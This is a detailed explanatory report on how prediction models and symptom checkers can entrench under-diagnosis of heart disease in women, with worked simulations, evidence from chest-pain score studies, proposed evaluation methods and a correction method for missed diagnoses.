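In a small simulation, 40 of 1,000 men and 40 of 1,000 women have coronary disease, a true prevalence of 4% in each group. Doctors test 80% of the men and 60% of the women, chosen at random within each sex. The test is always right, and nobody is diagnosed without it. The records therefore show 32 cases in men (3.2%) and 24 in women (2.4%). A developer trains a model on these records, and the health service uses the model to allocate another 1,400 tests the following year.

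If the service shares out the tests in proportion to the recorded rates, the ratio is 3.2 to 2.4, or 4 to 3. Men get 800 tests and women get 600, as before, and the split will repeat every year. The model has made a past difference in doctors' behaviour permanent without adding any bias.

Suppose instead that the service concentrates on the group that appears to be at higher risk by dividing tests in proportion to the squares of the recorded rates. The ratio is then 16 to 9, so men get 896 tests and women get 504. In the second year, the rule would give men more tests than there are men, so all 1,000 men are tested and women get the remaining 400.

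The table compares these rules with two other scenarios. In the first, half of the cases that doctors miss are later found and recorded. In the second, women's true prevalence is 3% instead of 4%.

| How the service shares out the tests | Tested after one round (men, women) | Tested after two rounds (men, women) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded rates | 80%, 60% | 80%, 60% |
| In proportion to their squares | 90%, 50% | 100%, 40% |
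| In proportion, and half of missed cases surface | 74%, 66% | 72%, 68% |
| In proportion, and women's true prevalence is 3% | 90%, 50% | 98%, 42% |

Entrenchment in this simulation therefore means that the gap persists. It grows only if testing responds more than proportionally to recorded risk, or if the disease really is rarer in women. The second condition is more realistic for coronary disease in middle age, and it poses a problem for both sides of the argument. A test finds disease in 4% of men and 3% of women, so moving tests to men finds more cases in total. But the service would eventually test only 40% of women, and its records would then show 3.3 times as much disease in men as in women, when the true ratio is 1.3.

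The gap shrinks if testing rises less than proportionally with the recorded rate. If the service allocated tests in proportion to the square roots of the recorded rates, it would test 75% of men and 65% of women after one round. A threshold can widen the gap. If the service tested everyone in any group with a recorded rate above 3%, it would test all the men and none of the women, and the next year's records would contain no disease in women. Real models give different women different risks, so a threshold would not exclude all of them, but it could exclude most of those with few risk factors.

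The loop also occurs only if the developer counts untested people as healthy. Dividing the recorded cases by the number of tests, instead of the number of people, gives 32 in 800 for men and 24 in 600 for women. Both are 4%, the true prevalence. This calculation gives the exact prevalence only because the simulated doctors chose patients at random. Real doctors test the people they are most worried about, so the share of positive tests overstates how common the disease is.

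Some missed heart disease is discovered later, for example when a hospital recognises a woman's second heart attack. The model that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues built to correct for missed diagnoses relies on similar late detection, because it assumes that late-stage disease prompts testing equally often in every group. But late detection corrects the records only after the women have become sicker. The correction is also incomplete, because some women die undiagnosed and a case recorded years late makes heart disease seem to begin later in women than it does.

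### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists have a general theory of such loops. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. They also define a point at which retraining no longer changes the model. If D(θ) stands for the data that arise while model θ is in use, then θ is "performatively stable" when

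θ = the model with the lowest average error on D(θ)

A stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to such a model under certain conditions, mainly that a small change in the model changes the resulting data only a little. The stable model's error is then also close to the lowest any model could achieve once in use.

The error, however, is measured against the recorded data. In the simulation with equal prevalence and proportional testing, any starting split reproduces itself, so 80% and 60% is a stable point, as are 70% for both sexes and 90% and 50%. A developer who found that retraining no longer changed the model, and that it was perfectly calibrated to each new year's records, could not tell from those findings whether women were getting enough tests.

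*Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey of the field, describes an extension to generative models that train on their own output. Retraining stabilizes as long as a small enough share of the new training data comes from earlier models. Chatbots learn mainly from text, so a chatbot's advice could return to its training data through web pages that repeat it, even if no woman's medical record changes.

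A model can also stay accurate while its use harms people, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited. They die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model distinguishes survivors from non-survivors even better than before.

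Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if its use makes outcomes worse for some group, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. Their proof covers a simple setting:

- The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic to predict one yes-or-no outcome.
- Doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.
- They now treat only people whose predicted probability is above a threshold.
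- The mix of patients stays the same.

In this setting, a model is always self-fulfilling if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, as radiotherapy does when the outcome is survival. The model is harmful if doctors withdraw treatment from a group that benefits from it, or start giving it to a group that it harms. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was on the original data.

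This does not carry over directly to a model that predicts heart attacks, because preventive treatment makes heart attacks less likely. If doctors had been treating everyone and then stopped treating women with a low predicted risk, those women would have more heart attacks. Their risk would move closer to that of the high-risk group, and this harm would lower the model's accuracy, as measured by the AUC. But the AUC would also fall if doctors had been treating no one and began to treat high-risk people successfully, so we can't tell from a fall alone whether the model is doing harm or good.

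The danger is greater for a model that predicts recorded diagnoses, because testing makes a recorded diagnosis more likely in anyone who has the disease. Suppose that 4% of men and 3% of women have it, and that doctors test everyone. A model that uses only sex has an AUC of 0.54, hardly better than chance. If doctors then use the model to test only men, the records contain no cases in women and the AUC rises to 0.76. The model seems much better, but 30 in every 1,000 women have undiagnosed disease. Van Amsterdam and colleagues judge harm by the outcome that the model predicts, so this example extends their argument beyond what they prove.

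They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed what happens to patients, and so has been useless for making decisions. The simulation with proportional testing fits this description. Judging whether a tool leaves women better or worse off requires comparing their outcomes with what would have happened without it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues cannot express that comparison, because it assumes that some model is always in use.

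### Chest-pain scores as a real test

Cardiologists already use models to decide which patients with stable chest pain should have a scan for narrowed coronary arteries. Stable pain comes and goes over weeks or longer. The 2019 European guidelines estimated the probability of narrowing from age, sex and the type of pain, and the 2024 guidelines added five risk factors, such as smoking and diabetes. Andreotti, Thiele and colleagues (2026), in *Great debate*, explain that the score is meant partly to avoid unnecessary tests, and that doctors should consider not testing when the probability is very low, with a cut-off of 5%.

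The scores give women lower values. In *New Risk Factor-Weighted Clinical Likelihood (RF-CL) in Diagnosis of Chronic Coronary Syndrome*, Nurutdinov, Akselrod and colleagues (2026) applied the 2024 score to 222 patients in Moscow and found a median of 17% for men and 6% for women. In *Comparison of Risk Assessment Strategies*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to 17,612 Chinese patients and found that it would have left 56% of the women without a scan, compared with 38% of the men.

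Much of this difference is real. The Scottish trial SCOT-HEART randomly assigned patients with stable chest pain to standard care alone or with a CT scan of the coronary arteries. *Validation of European Society of Cardiology pre-test probabilities* (Bing, Singh and colleagues, 2020) compared the 2019 estimates with the scan results. For patients in their sixties with typical angina, the estimates were 44% for men and 16% for women, and the scans showed narrowed arteries in 53% and 27%. The estimates were too low for both sexes, but men did have more disease. Women in their fifties with typical angina had an estimate of 13%, just under the 15% at which testing was appropriate under the 2019 guidelines. The scans showed disease in 18% of them, although that is only 12 of 66 women.

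Rules can miss a larger share of women's cases than of men's even when few of the women they class as low risk have disease. *Sex Differences in Two International Guidelines for Assessing Obstructive Coronary Artery Disease* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of the 2019 rules to 542 patients in Beijing who had all had scans. Among the patients classed as low risk, 4% of the women and 11% of the men had narrowed arteries, which suggests that the rules were safer for women. But the low-risk group included so many more women than men that the rules would have missed 6 of the 47 women with disease (13%) and 8 of the 99 men (8%). These numbers are too small to show which sex the rules serve worse.

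The more important question is whether women who go without a scan later have more heart attacks. SCOT-HEART provides the best evidence. Mangion, Adamson and colleagues (2019), in *Sex associations and computed tomography coronary angiography-guided management*, followed its patients for a median of 4.8 years:

| | Heart attack or coronary death, standard care | The same, with a CT scan added | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
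|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22 of 910 (2.4%) | 11 of 911 (1.2%) | 0.50 (0.24 to 1.04) |
| Men | 59 of 1,163 (5.1%) | 37 of 1,162 (3.2%) | 0.63 (0.42 to 0.95) |

Women without the scan had twice as many heart attacks and coronary deaths, but the total was only 33 and the confidence interval just includes no difference. A scan cannot prevent a heart attack by itself, so it probably helped by changing treatment. Doctors changed preventive drugs for 18% of the women who were assigned a scan and 4% of those who were not.

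The trial doesn't show what happens when a low score leads to no testing, because it assigned scans at random and 82% of the women in standard care had an exercise test. Bing and colleagues provide more relevant evidence by dividing patients according to their score. Among those with scores below 5%, 1.8% had a heart attack or coronary death without the scan and 1.0% with it. Among those with scores between 5% and 15%, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. Women made up most of both groups, but they did not report these results by sex, and chance could easily explain the differences.

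The PRECISE trial did test a policy of deferring tests, in patients whom a different score placed at minimal risk. Physician's Weekly reports that of these 422 patients, 214 were assigned to wait and 208 to have the usual tests. *Deferred Testing in Stable Outpatients With Suspected Coronary Artery Disease* (Udelson, Kelsey and colleagues, 2023) reports no adverse events under the waiting policy and similar relief of symptoms in the two groups. With 214 patients, however, a true event rate of up to about 1.4% could still produce no events. Jiang and colleagues also found few deaths and heart attacks among patients whom the 2024 score would leave untested (3.9% over almost six years, against 13% in the others), but all of their patients had been scanned and some were treated as a result.

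The scores lead to fewer scans for women, and scans may prevent heart attacks in women. But no study described here shows that women left untested because of a low score later had more heart attacks.

In the SCOT-HEART clinics, doctors wrongly diagnosed coronary disease more often in women and missed it more often in men, which also complicates the idea that doctors mainly overlook heart disease in women. Among patients who doctors initially thought had or might have coronary disease, adding a scan led them to withdraw the diagnosis in 27% of women and 7% of men. Among patients who doctors thought did not have it, adding a scan reversed that view in 14% of women and 20% of men.

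That finding depends on scans that, like the scores, are used to identify narrowed arteries. Andreotti and colleagues note that angina can also occur without them. Nurutdinov and colleagues cite estimates that about 60% of women and 30% of men with stable angina have a reduced blood supply without badly narrowed arteries. In their own patients, the score had an AUC of 0.72 in men and 0.48 in women for predicting a positive stress test. The result for women was no better than chance, although few women had a positive test. *Gender-Related Differences in Chest Pain Syndromes* reports that traditional scores underestimate later cardiovascular events in women with chest pain and no narrowed arteries. A low score may therefore be accurate for narrowed arteries but still give a woman too much reassurance about her heart.

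The scores are also less exposed to the feedback loop than the simulation suggests. Their developers used patients who had already had a scan or an angiogram, and calculated the rate of disease among them. If doctors stop scanning low-risk women, those women drop out of the data instead of being counted as healthy. The women they still scan will tend to have more risk factors, so the recorded rate of disease in women could even rise. A model trained on general medical records would be more vulnerable, because women without a diagnosis are usually counted as not having the disease.

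### Whether anyone has observed the whole loop

No study appears to have followed a self-directed tool through the whole feedback loop, in which different advice for women leads to fewer tests, then to fewer recorded cases, and then to a retrained model that estimates a lower risk for women. The closest example is the K Health checker, which its developers retrained on data from its own platform, but nothing published about it shows an effect on women's heart disease.

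Ubie, a Japanese symptom checker, offers another possible route for advice to feed back into later data. When people return to the site, it asks whether they have seen a doctor and what the diagnosis was, and links the answers to their earlier session. In *Medical Consultation and HIV Testing After AI-Based Symptom Check*, Taguchi, Hirahara and colleagues (2026) used these data to study people whose symptoms suggested HIV or another sexually transmitted infection. They had seen a doctor after about 25% of 424,893 sessions. The study did not examine heart disease or report that Ubie trains its checker on the answers.

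If a company did train a heart model on this kind of data, the result would depend on how it handled the other 75% of sessions. Counting them as healthy would recreate the conditions of the simulation. Leaving them out would avoid that error, but the model would learn only from people who had seen a doctor and come back to report it. A woman who stayed home because the checker had reassured her would be missing from the data, whether or not she had heart disease.

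## How to test a self-directed tool for these harms

Developers often validate a symptom checker by entering written cases and counting how often its answers agree with a doctor's. That leaves four questions open: whether the tool sends women with real heart attacks to hospital as often as it sends men, whether sex alone changes its advice, whether doctors missed cases in the data behind it, and what people do after reading the advice. A test programme could address these one at a time.

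Tests can build on the framework that Kopka and Feufel (2026) set out in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support*. They recommend sampling cases from real patients in the proportions that users bring them to these tools, asking two panels of physicians to agree on the right urgency, and having at least two people enter each case. Tools that do well would go on to studies with users and then to a clinical trial.

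The framework covers all of medicine, and parts of it could hide a problem with women's heart attacks. Its suggested minimum is 45 cases, and a set that matched users' usual complaints might contain only one or two heart attacks. Testers also drop any case on which the tools that score best overall do no better than the rest. This removes cases with doubtful answers, but it could also remove a case of a woman's heart attack that the best tools miss as often as the others. Kopka and Feufel would let testers keep a plausible case that no tool solves if doctors can solve it, but they make no such exception for a case that a few weak tools get right.

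### Step 1: confirmed cases

The first step is to measure how many people with acute coronary syndrome the tool sends to hospital. Adults with possible heart symptoms would enter their own symptoms, and researchers would then establish their diagnoses. The systematic review *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* suggests recruiting in outpatient clinics and emergency waiting areas. It found that in most earlier studies the symptoms were entered by clinicians, who may describe them differently from patients. People in a waiting room will usually have the necessary tests anyway, but they have already decided to seek care, so researchers should also recruit people who consult the tool at home.

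Everyone needs the same follow-up, whatever the tool advised. Suppose 40 users have the syndrome, and the tool sends 30 to hospital and tells 10 to wait. If doctors later diagnose only 2 of those 10, the tool will appear to have caught 30 of 32 cases, or 94%, when its true sensitivity is 75%. Testing every user who was told to wait would be expensive, but researchers could promptly test a random sample of them and scale up the result.

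A panel of doctors would then decide who had the syndrome, using blood results, heart tracings, scans and a month of follow-up. Troponin alone is not enough for a diagnosis, because it rises in other illnesses and usually stays normal in unstable angina. The panel should use separate troponin limits for women and men, since a shared limit can miss heart attacks in women. But separate limits brought no benefit with one of the tests described earlier, so the study should also report its results with a shared limit.

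The panel's own bias could affect its decisions in borderline cases. To reduce this risk, the laboratory could apply the correct limit and report only "above" or "below", and an assistant could remove the patient's sex from the notes. The panel should not treat a stent as proof of disease, or its absence as proof of health, because women receive fewer stents.

The results should give sensitivity at the threshold for emergency care, under-caution, over-caution and net benefit, each by sex and age. They should also show how far the advice fell short. Telling a woman with a heart attack to see a GP today lowers the tool's sensitivity as much as telling her to rest, but telling her to rest puts her in more danger.

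### Net benefit

A tool can raise its sensitivity simply by sending more people to hospital, so the study also needs a measure that counts needless visits. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the formula:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people, TP (true positives) is the number with the disease whom the tool sends to hospital, FP (false positives) is the number it sends without the disease, and t is the action threshold. The last term is the weight given to a needless visit. The paper's example is a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. For him, missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each false positive counts as a quarter of a true positive. With a threshold of 2%, each needless visit counts as 1/49 of a true positive.

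The table applies this to 1,000 women, 40 of whom have acute coronary syndrome. The figures are invented. Every version of the tool sends 300 women without the syndrome to hospital.

| Policy | Cases sent to hospital | Needless visits | Net benefit per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send everyone | 40 | 960 | 20.4 |
| Tool with 85% sensitivity | 34 | 300 | 27.9 |
| Tool with 75% sensitivity | 30 | 300 | 23.9 |
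| Tool with 60% sensitivity | 24 | 300 | 17.9 |

A net benefit of 27.9 is equivalent to finding about 28 cases with no needless visits. The tool with 60% sensitivity spares 660 women a needless visit, but it misses so many cases that sending every woman for a visit would be better.

Testers should compare the tool's net benefit with that of sending everyone for assessment, separately within each sex. This is fairer than comparing women's net benefit directly with men's, because the highest possible net benefit is the share of people who have the disease. If 5% of men and 3% of women have it, even a perfect tool scores 50 per 1,000 for men and 30 per 1,000 for women.

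The result also depends on the threshold, which people reasonably disagree about, so the study should report net benefit over a range of thresholds, perhaps from 1% to 5%. This works even for a chatbot that gives no probabilities, because the formula needs only the counts and a weight. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* extends the method to outcomes with more than two categories. That would suit chest pain, which can come from a heart attack, another urgent condition or something harmless.

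Net benefit is reliable only if the diagnoses used to calculate it are correct. If the tool correctly sends a woman to hospital but the panel misses her heart attack, the formula counts her visit as needless and lowers the tool's net benefit.

### How many people the study needs

Suppose that a tool's true sensitivity is 85% in men and 75% in women. The number of confirmed cases needed in each sex is approximately

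[1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two sensitivities and m is their average. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% level of significance, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a at 0.85 and b at 0.75, the answer is about 250 cases in each sex. If 4% of the people recruited have the syndrome, the study needs some 6,250 users of each sex.

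Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. Distinguishing 85% from 80% takes about 900 cases in each sex, which means over 22,000 users of each. Younger women are even harder to study, because so few of them have the disease. If 1% of women under 55 had it, finding 250 cases would take 25,000 of them. Recruiting patients whom hospitals have already diagnosed would be much cheaper, but it would leave out the women whose heart attacks doctors missed.

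By this standard, the existing test on real heart attacks was very small. Wallace and colleagues studied 76 men and 24 women, so a true gap of 10 percentage points between the sexes in one checker would reach statistical significance less than one time in five. One of the seven checkers had a larger gap than the average, recommending urgent treatment for 96% of the men and 75% of the women. That difference was significant at the 1% level, but with seven checkers there was roughly a 7% chance that at least one would show such a result by luck. A buyer or regulator therefore needs results for the particular product from a study large enough to be reliable.

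### Step 2: paired profiles

Testing a tool on confirmed cases can show that it serves women worse, but not why, because the men and women in the study will also differ in age, symptoms and other ways. Paired profiles that differ only in sex isolate the effect of sex. To avoid the weaknesses of earlier tests, researchers should run each version of a profile many times, in random order, and start a new session each time so that a chatbot cannot draw on the previous conversation.

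Repeated runs show how much a tool's answers vary when the input stays the same. In *EQUITRIAGE*, the triage level changed in only about 0.4% of repeats of an identical note, so random variation can explain very little of the 11.7% of pairs in which Gemini's level changed. Smaller gaps take more runs to detect. If a tool recommends emergency care in 90% of runs for a man and 80% for a woman, detecting the difference takes about 200 runs of each version. With 30 runs of each, the woman's figure would have to fall to about 59% for the difference to be detectable. But 200 runs of one case don't show how the tool handles other cases, so it is usually better to test many cases with a few runs each.

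Researchers should change the patient's name and stated sex both separately and together. *EQUITRIAGE* found that Gemini tended to rate women as less urgent only when both changed, so a test that changed only the stated sex would have missed this. DeepSeek showed the same tendency when only the stated sex changed.

The cases should cover several symptom patterns, with and without chest pressure. They should include patients from their thirties to their eighties, since earlier tests found gaps only at some ages. Some versions should add an old anxiety diagnosis or a remark that the family thinks stress is the cause.

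How symptoms are worded matters too. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* warns that written cases may overstate a checker's accuracy, because patients enter their symptoms less reliably and more ambiguously than testers do. Kopka and Feufel reduce variation in how symptoms are entered by giving testers a strict protocol and recording the advice that most of them receive. That makes studies easier to compare, but if two testers are told to go to hospital and the third is told to stay at home, the case counts as an emergency recommendation, even though a real user could get the third tester's answer.

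A better test would use messages that patients with confirmed acute coronary syndrome wrote themselves, and submit each one twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's. The results might look like these invented figures for the share sent to hospital:

| | Presented as a man's | Presented as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that men wrote | 90% | 85% |
| Messages that women wrote | 80% | 75% |

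Given the messages people actually wrote, the tool would send men to hospital 90% of the time and women 75% of the time. Of that 15-point gap, 5 points come from the stated sex and 10 from differences in what men and women wrote. An ordinary paired-profile test, which changes only the stated sex, would detect only the 5-point difference.

To decide which of two different answers is wrong, clinicians should estimate a range for each version's risk before seeing any of the tool's answers. Advice to stay at home is not cautious enough if the whole range is above 2%. If the ranges include 2%, different advice for the two versions could be right, and the researchers would need to examine the base rates.

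Testers should also check the tool's explanations, because a language model's explanations are an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer. If a chatbot says it recommended hospital because of the patient's nausea, the tester can remove the nausea from the description and see whether the advice changes. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, warn that bias can also appear in tone, framing and the priority given to recommendations. Scoring should therefore cover whether the emergency advice comes first or follows several paragraphs about stress.

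The systematic review of symptom checkers recommends publishing the cases openly so that others can repeat the tests, but a chatbot's training data may later include the published cases and answers. Researchers could publish some of the cases and keep the rest private for testing new versions.

### Step 3: missed disease in the reference data

A tool could pass both these steps for most women and still rely on base rates that leave out missed cases. That omission would affect its advice to women near the threshold. Three checks on the source records can help show whether doctors missed more disease in women.

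One way to check for under-recognition is to compare how severe the disease was in women and men when doctors found it. If doctors generally find coronary disease later in women, women should have more damage to the heart muscle at diagnosis, or more scars from earlier unrecognised heart attacks, than men of the same age. The comparison needs to allow for how long people waited before seeking help, because disease also advances during that time. Counting narrowed arteries would be a poor measure of severity, since women more often than men have a reduced blood supply to the heart without narrowed arteries.

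Another check is to follow people whom doctors reassured and count later heart attacks and deaths. Comparing only the rates among reassured patients can hide a difference between the sexes. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women go to hospital with chest pain, and that 100 of the men and 50 of the women are having a heart attack. Doctors send home 5 of those men and 5 of those women, along with everyone who isn't having a heart attack. About 0.5% of the patients sent home were having a heart attack, for both sexes, but doctors missed 5% of the men's heart attacks and 10% of the women's. A study should report both figures, because the first measures how safe it is to be reassured and the second measures how far the records understate the disease.

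Researchers can also compare the yield of tests, meaning the share that find disease, in women and men. If doctors need a stronger suspicion of disease to test a woman than a man, a larger share of women's tests should be positive. But the average yield also depends on how many patients are well above the threshold for testing, and how high their risk is. Suppose that doctors test everyone with a risk above 5%. Half the men tested have a risk of 6% and half have 30%, so 18% of their tests are positive. Half the women tested have a risk of 6% and half have 10%, so 8% of their tests are positive. The averages would suggest that doctors test women too readily, even though the threshold is the same for both sexes. Researchers should therefore compare yields among patients who only just qualified for a test.

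None of these checks gives the detection rate itself. If they all suggest that doctors missed more disease in women, the developer can recalculate women's risks under several plausible detection rates and report which women's advice would change.

### Step 4: what users do

Good advice can fail if people misunderstand or ignore it. Kopka and Feufel recommend testing tools with users before any trial with real patients, because written cases cannot show whether people make better decisions with the tool than without it. A trial could then randomly assign people with new symptoms to use the tool or to seek advice as they normally would. Once a tool is widely used, a company could instead compare two versions, such as one with a 2% threshold and another with a 1% threshold.

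The most relevant outcome is how soon people with acute coronary syndrome reach hospital. Suppose that 60% get there on the same day without the tool and 50% with it. Detecting that difference takes about 390 confirmed cases in each arm. If 4% of participants have the syndrome, a trial that tests for the difference separately in women and men needs nearly 39,000 people. Companies have enough users for a trial of this size. Liu and Liu cite OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

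Such a trial should measure harm by deaths and by heart attacks that are already severe when the patient arrives at hospital, rather than by the number of diagnoses, because a tool that wrongly reassures women would also lower that number. Deaths and severe heart attacks are harder to miss, but they are less common than diagnoses, so the trial would have to be even larger.

Monitoring after release can pick up harms that are too rare for a trial to detect, but a company may never learn what happened to a user who closes the app and does not come back. If she later goes to hospital, the hospital has no reason to tell the company and may not know that she used the tool. If she dies at home, her family may not know that she used it either. The company is more likely to hear from someone who went to an emergency department on the tool's advice, waited six hours and turned out to have nothing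 wrong. This feedback could push the company to make the tool less cautious.

Liu and Liu propose adverse-event reporting, regular transparency reports and independent safety evaluation after release. These would help, but people can only report an adverse event if they connect the harm with the advice. Data linkage could also reveal harms that nobody had reported. With users' consent, an independent body could match their sessions to hospital records and death registrations, and give the company only totals by sex, age and advice. The company would then know, for example, how many of the women it told to stay at home had a heart attack or died within 30 days. Researchers have already linked NHS 111 telephone calls to later care, although the advice was missing for most calls.

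Linkage cannot include anonymous users, the people who consent may differ from those who refuse, and an undiagnosed heart attack will still be missing from the records unless the person dies. Linkage is also easier in a national health service than in the United States, where records are spread across many organisations. Liu and Liu point out that the main American health privacy law generally does not cover what people tell a consumer chatbot. The law does cover most hospitals, so a company may hold a user's symptoms under few restrictions and still be unable to get the diagnosis.

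### What the reporting and dataset standards ask for

Three international standards already cover parts of this programme. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or evaluate a prediction model. Several are relevant to heart disease in women. Researchers should describe known health inequalities, say whether they assessed the outcome consistently across groups, explain how they chose any threshold, and give performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups. They should also describe any treatments that participants received and how the analysis handled those treatments, which would expose the confusion between usual-care and untreated risk. But the statement covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully by stating that doctors probably missed more disease in women and that nobody had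 measured how much.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging the quality of a model and the risk of bias in its evaluation. One is whether researchers defined and assessed outcomes in a similar way for all participants. This question is useful for detecting unequal testing, but with troponin an assessor could wrongly favour a single limit over separate limits for women and men because it treats everyone alike, even when it misses more of women's heart attacks. An assessor who knows about this problem could catch it under a neighbouring question, on whether the outcome was assessed appropriately. *PROBAST+AI* also lists net benefit as a suitable measure of performance.

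*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the 29 STANDING Together recommendations on health data, 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them. Creators should identify labels at high risk of bias. One of the paper's examples of a label is a diagnosis of heart attack based on raised troponin. Creators should also describe changes over time, such as a new blood test. A developer would then know that records from before and after a change in troponin testing are not comparable. Users of the data should report performance for groups at risk of harm and plan how to monitor those risks after release. Alderman and colleagues did not design the recommendations specifically for large general-purpose models but consider them broadly relevant. Such a model learns from so much text that nobody could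 document all of it in this way.

None of the three standards sets a minimum sensitivity for women, a sample size or an acceptable number of missed heart attacks. None specifically requires paired profiles, an estimate of the detection rate or a trial of what users do. Moons and colleagues acknowledge that a model's fairness is ultimately assessed in daily use. For a self-directed tool, that assessment depends on outcomes the company usually cannot see.

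## How to reduce the harms by design

A design change helps only if it addresses the fault that causes the harm. Correcting the source data for missed cases achieves little if the tool bases its advice on the most likely cause of a woman's symptoms. If the model lacks the information to tell high-risk women from low-risk ones, neither that correction nor a lower threshold will help.

### Correcting for missed diagnoses

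In May 2026, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues published a method that tries to recover missed cases from the records themselves. It relies on a clue that ordinary risk models ignore, which is how advanced the disease was when doctors found it. If doctors test one group less often, more of that group's cases will go unnoticed until they are severe. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the disease into three stages: none, early and late. The stages are hidden, because in any six-month period the records show a person's stage only if a doctor ordered a test.
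2. Estimate how often people develop the disease, how quickly early disease becomes late, and how often doctors test each group. The program looks for the values that make the recorded pattern of tests and results most probable.
3. Ask what would have happened if doctors had tested the under-tested group like a reference group. For each person, the program calculates the probability of a diagnosis by the end of the study at the reference group's testing rate. The person's risk of the disease stays the same.
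4. Re-impute the outcomes, which means filling in the diagnoses that are probably missing. The program keeps every recorded diagnosis and leaves the reference group alone. It then marks some undiagnosed people in the other group as cases, at random but in line with their probabilities.
5. Train an ordinary risk model on the altered records.

Statisticians call the model in the second step a hidden Markov model. "Markov" means that a person's next stage depends only on their current one.

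Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues first tried the method on 50,000 simulated people, a fifth of them in an under-tested group. In each period, doctors tested 10% of the reference group's early cases and 5% of the under-tested group's, and early disease had a 10% chance of becoming late. At those rates, doctors would eventually catch about 53% of the reference group's cases while they were still early, compared with 34% of the under-tested group's. The method works backwards from differences like this one.

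For every 100 cases that a standard model predicted in the under-tested group, doctors found 134 when they tested everyone at the reference rate. The correction lowered that figure to 102. Leaving group membership out of the model, as critics often suggest, lowered it only from 134 to 130.

The researchers then used the method to predict chronic kidney disease over five years in the UK Biobank volunteers described earlier. The reference group was people whom doctors watch closely, such as those with diabetes. Among people without diabetes, there were 155 observed cases for every 100 that the standard model predicted, and 101 for every 100 that the corrected model predicted. This result is weaker evidence than the simulation, because nobody knew who had undiagnosed kidney disease. The observed cases included ones that the method itself had filled in, so the corrected model's predictions were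 bound to match them well. The method's estimate that doctors had diagnosed 58% of cases by the end of the five years is more encouraging, because it roughly agrees with earlier British research, which put the share at about half.

The correction also adjusts risk only to what would be recorded at the reference group's detection rate. In the earlier example, doctors detected 90% of men's cases and 70% of women's. With men as the reference group, the method would raise women's recorded risk from 4.2% to 5.4%, still below their true risk of 6%. The ratio between the sexes would be right, but both risks would be 10% below their true values.

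### Whether the method would work for heart attacks

Kidney disease develops over years, while a heart attack happens within hours. The table compares the method's main assumptions with what happens in heart disease.

| Assumption | Heart disease |
|---|---|
| The disease moves from early to late and never back | Troponin returns to normal within about two weeks, so a later blood test will not reveal a missed heart attack |
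| Early disease becomes late at the same pace in both groups | The pace may differ between women and men |
| Late disease prompts testing equally in both groups | Women with STEMI more often get a wrong first diagnosis, and some people die undiagnosed |
| Tests are always right | Shared troponin limits can miss more heart attacks in women |
| Testing rates stay the same over time | Hospitals have changed their troponin tests |

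The first assumption clearly fails for heart attacks. The method might still work for coronary disease as a whole, with narrowed arteries as the early stage and a heart attack as the late one, but the other assumptions would remain doubtful. *Tailoring cardiovascular risk prediction to females* (Ashcroft, de Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reports that women have their first cardiovascular event about a decade later than men on average, and that the disease then speeds up as they age. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues made the disease progress faster in the simulated under-tested group, the method counted some of the effect of that faster progression as missed diagnoses. It therefore overcorrected, and only 90 cases occurred for every 100 predicted.

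Imperfect tests caused a larger error in the other direction. When the simulated tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, 120 cases occurred for every 100 that the corrected model predicted. That was still better than the standard model's 133. But those tests were equally unreliable in both groups, whereas some heart tests are less reliable in women.

The method could adjust the risk estimates for the wrong sex. In the Minnesota study described earlier, doctors had diagnosed coronary disease before the first heart attack more often in women than in men. Unless the women's greater age explained the difference, the method would raise the men's estimated risk, on the assumption that doctors had tested them too little.

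Choosing an outcome that doctors seldom miss requires fewer assumptions. A developer could count only coronary deaths and heart attacks diagnosed using a high-sensitivity troponin test with separate thresholds for women and men. In the Scottish hospitals, changing the test alone narrowed the recorded gap between the sexes. However, the developer would have to discard years of older records, which would leave fewer cases to learn from, especially among young women.

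For a symptom checker, using the better outcome seems safer, because users need to know about a possible heart attack now, and hospital tests can usually confirm it or rule it out. The hidden-stage method is more promising for calculators of long-term risk, though it would first need testing on people who had all had heart scans.

### Checking for danger before ranking causes

If the fault is that a tool bases its advice on the most likely cause, the remedy is an urgency layer, a separate step that runs before the tool ranks any causes. This step adds up the probabilities of all the conditions that need emergency care and compares the total with the action threshold.

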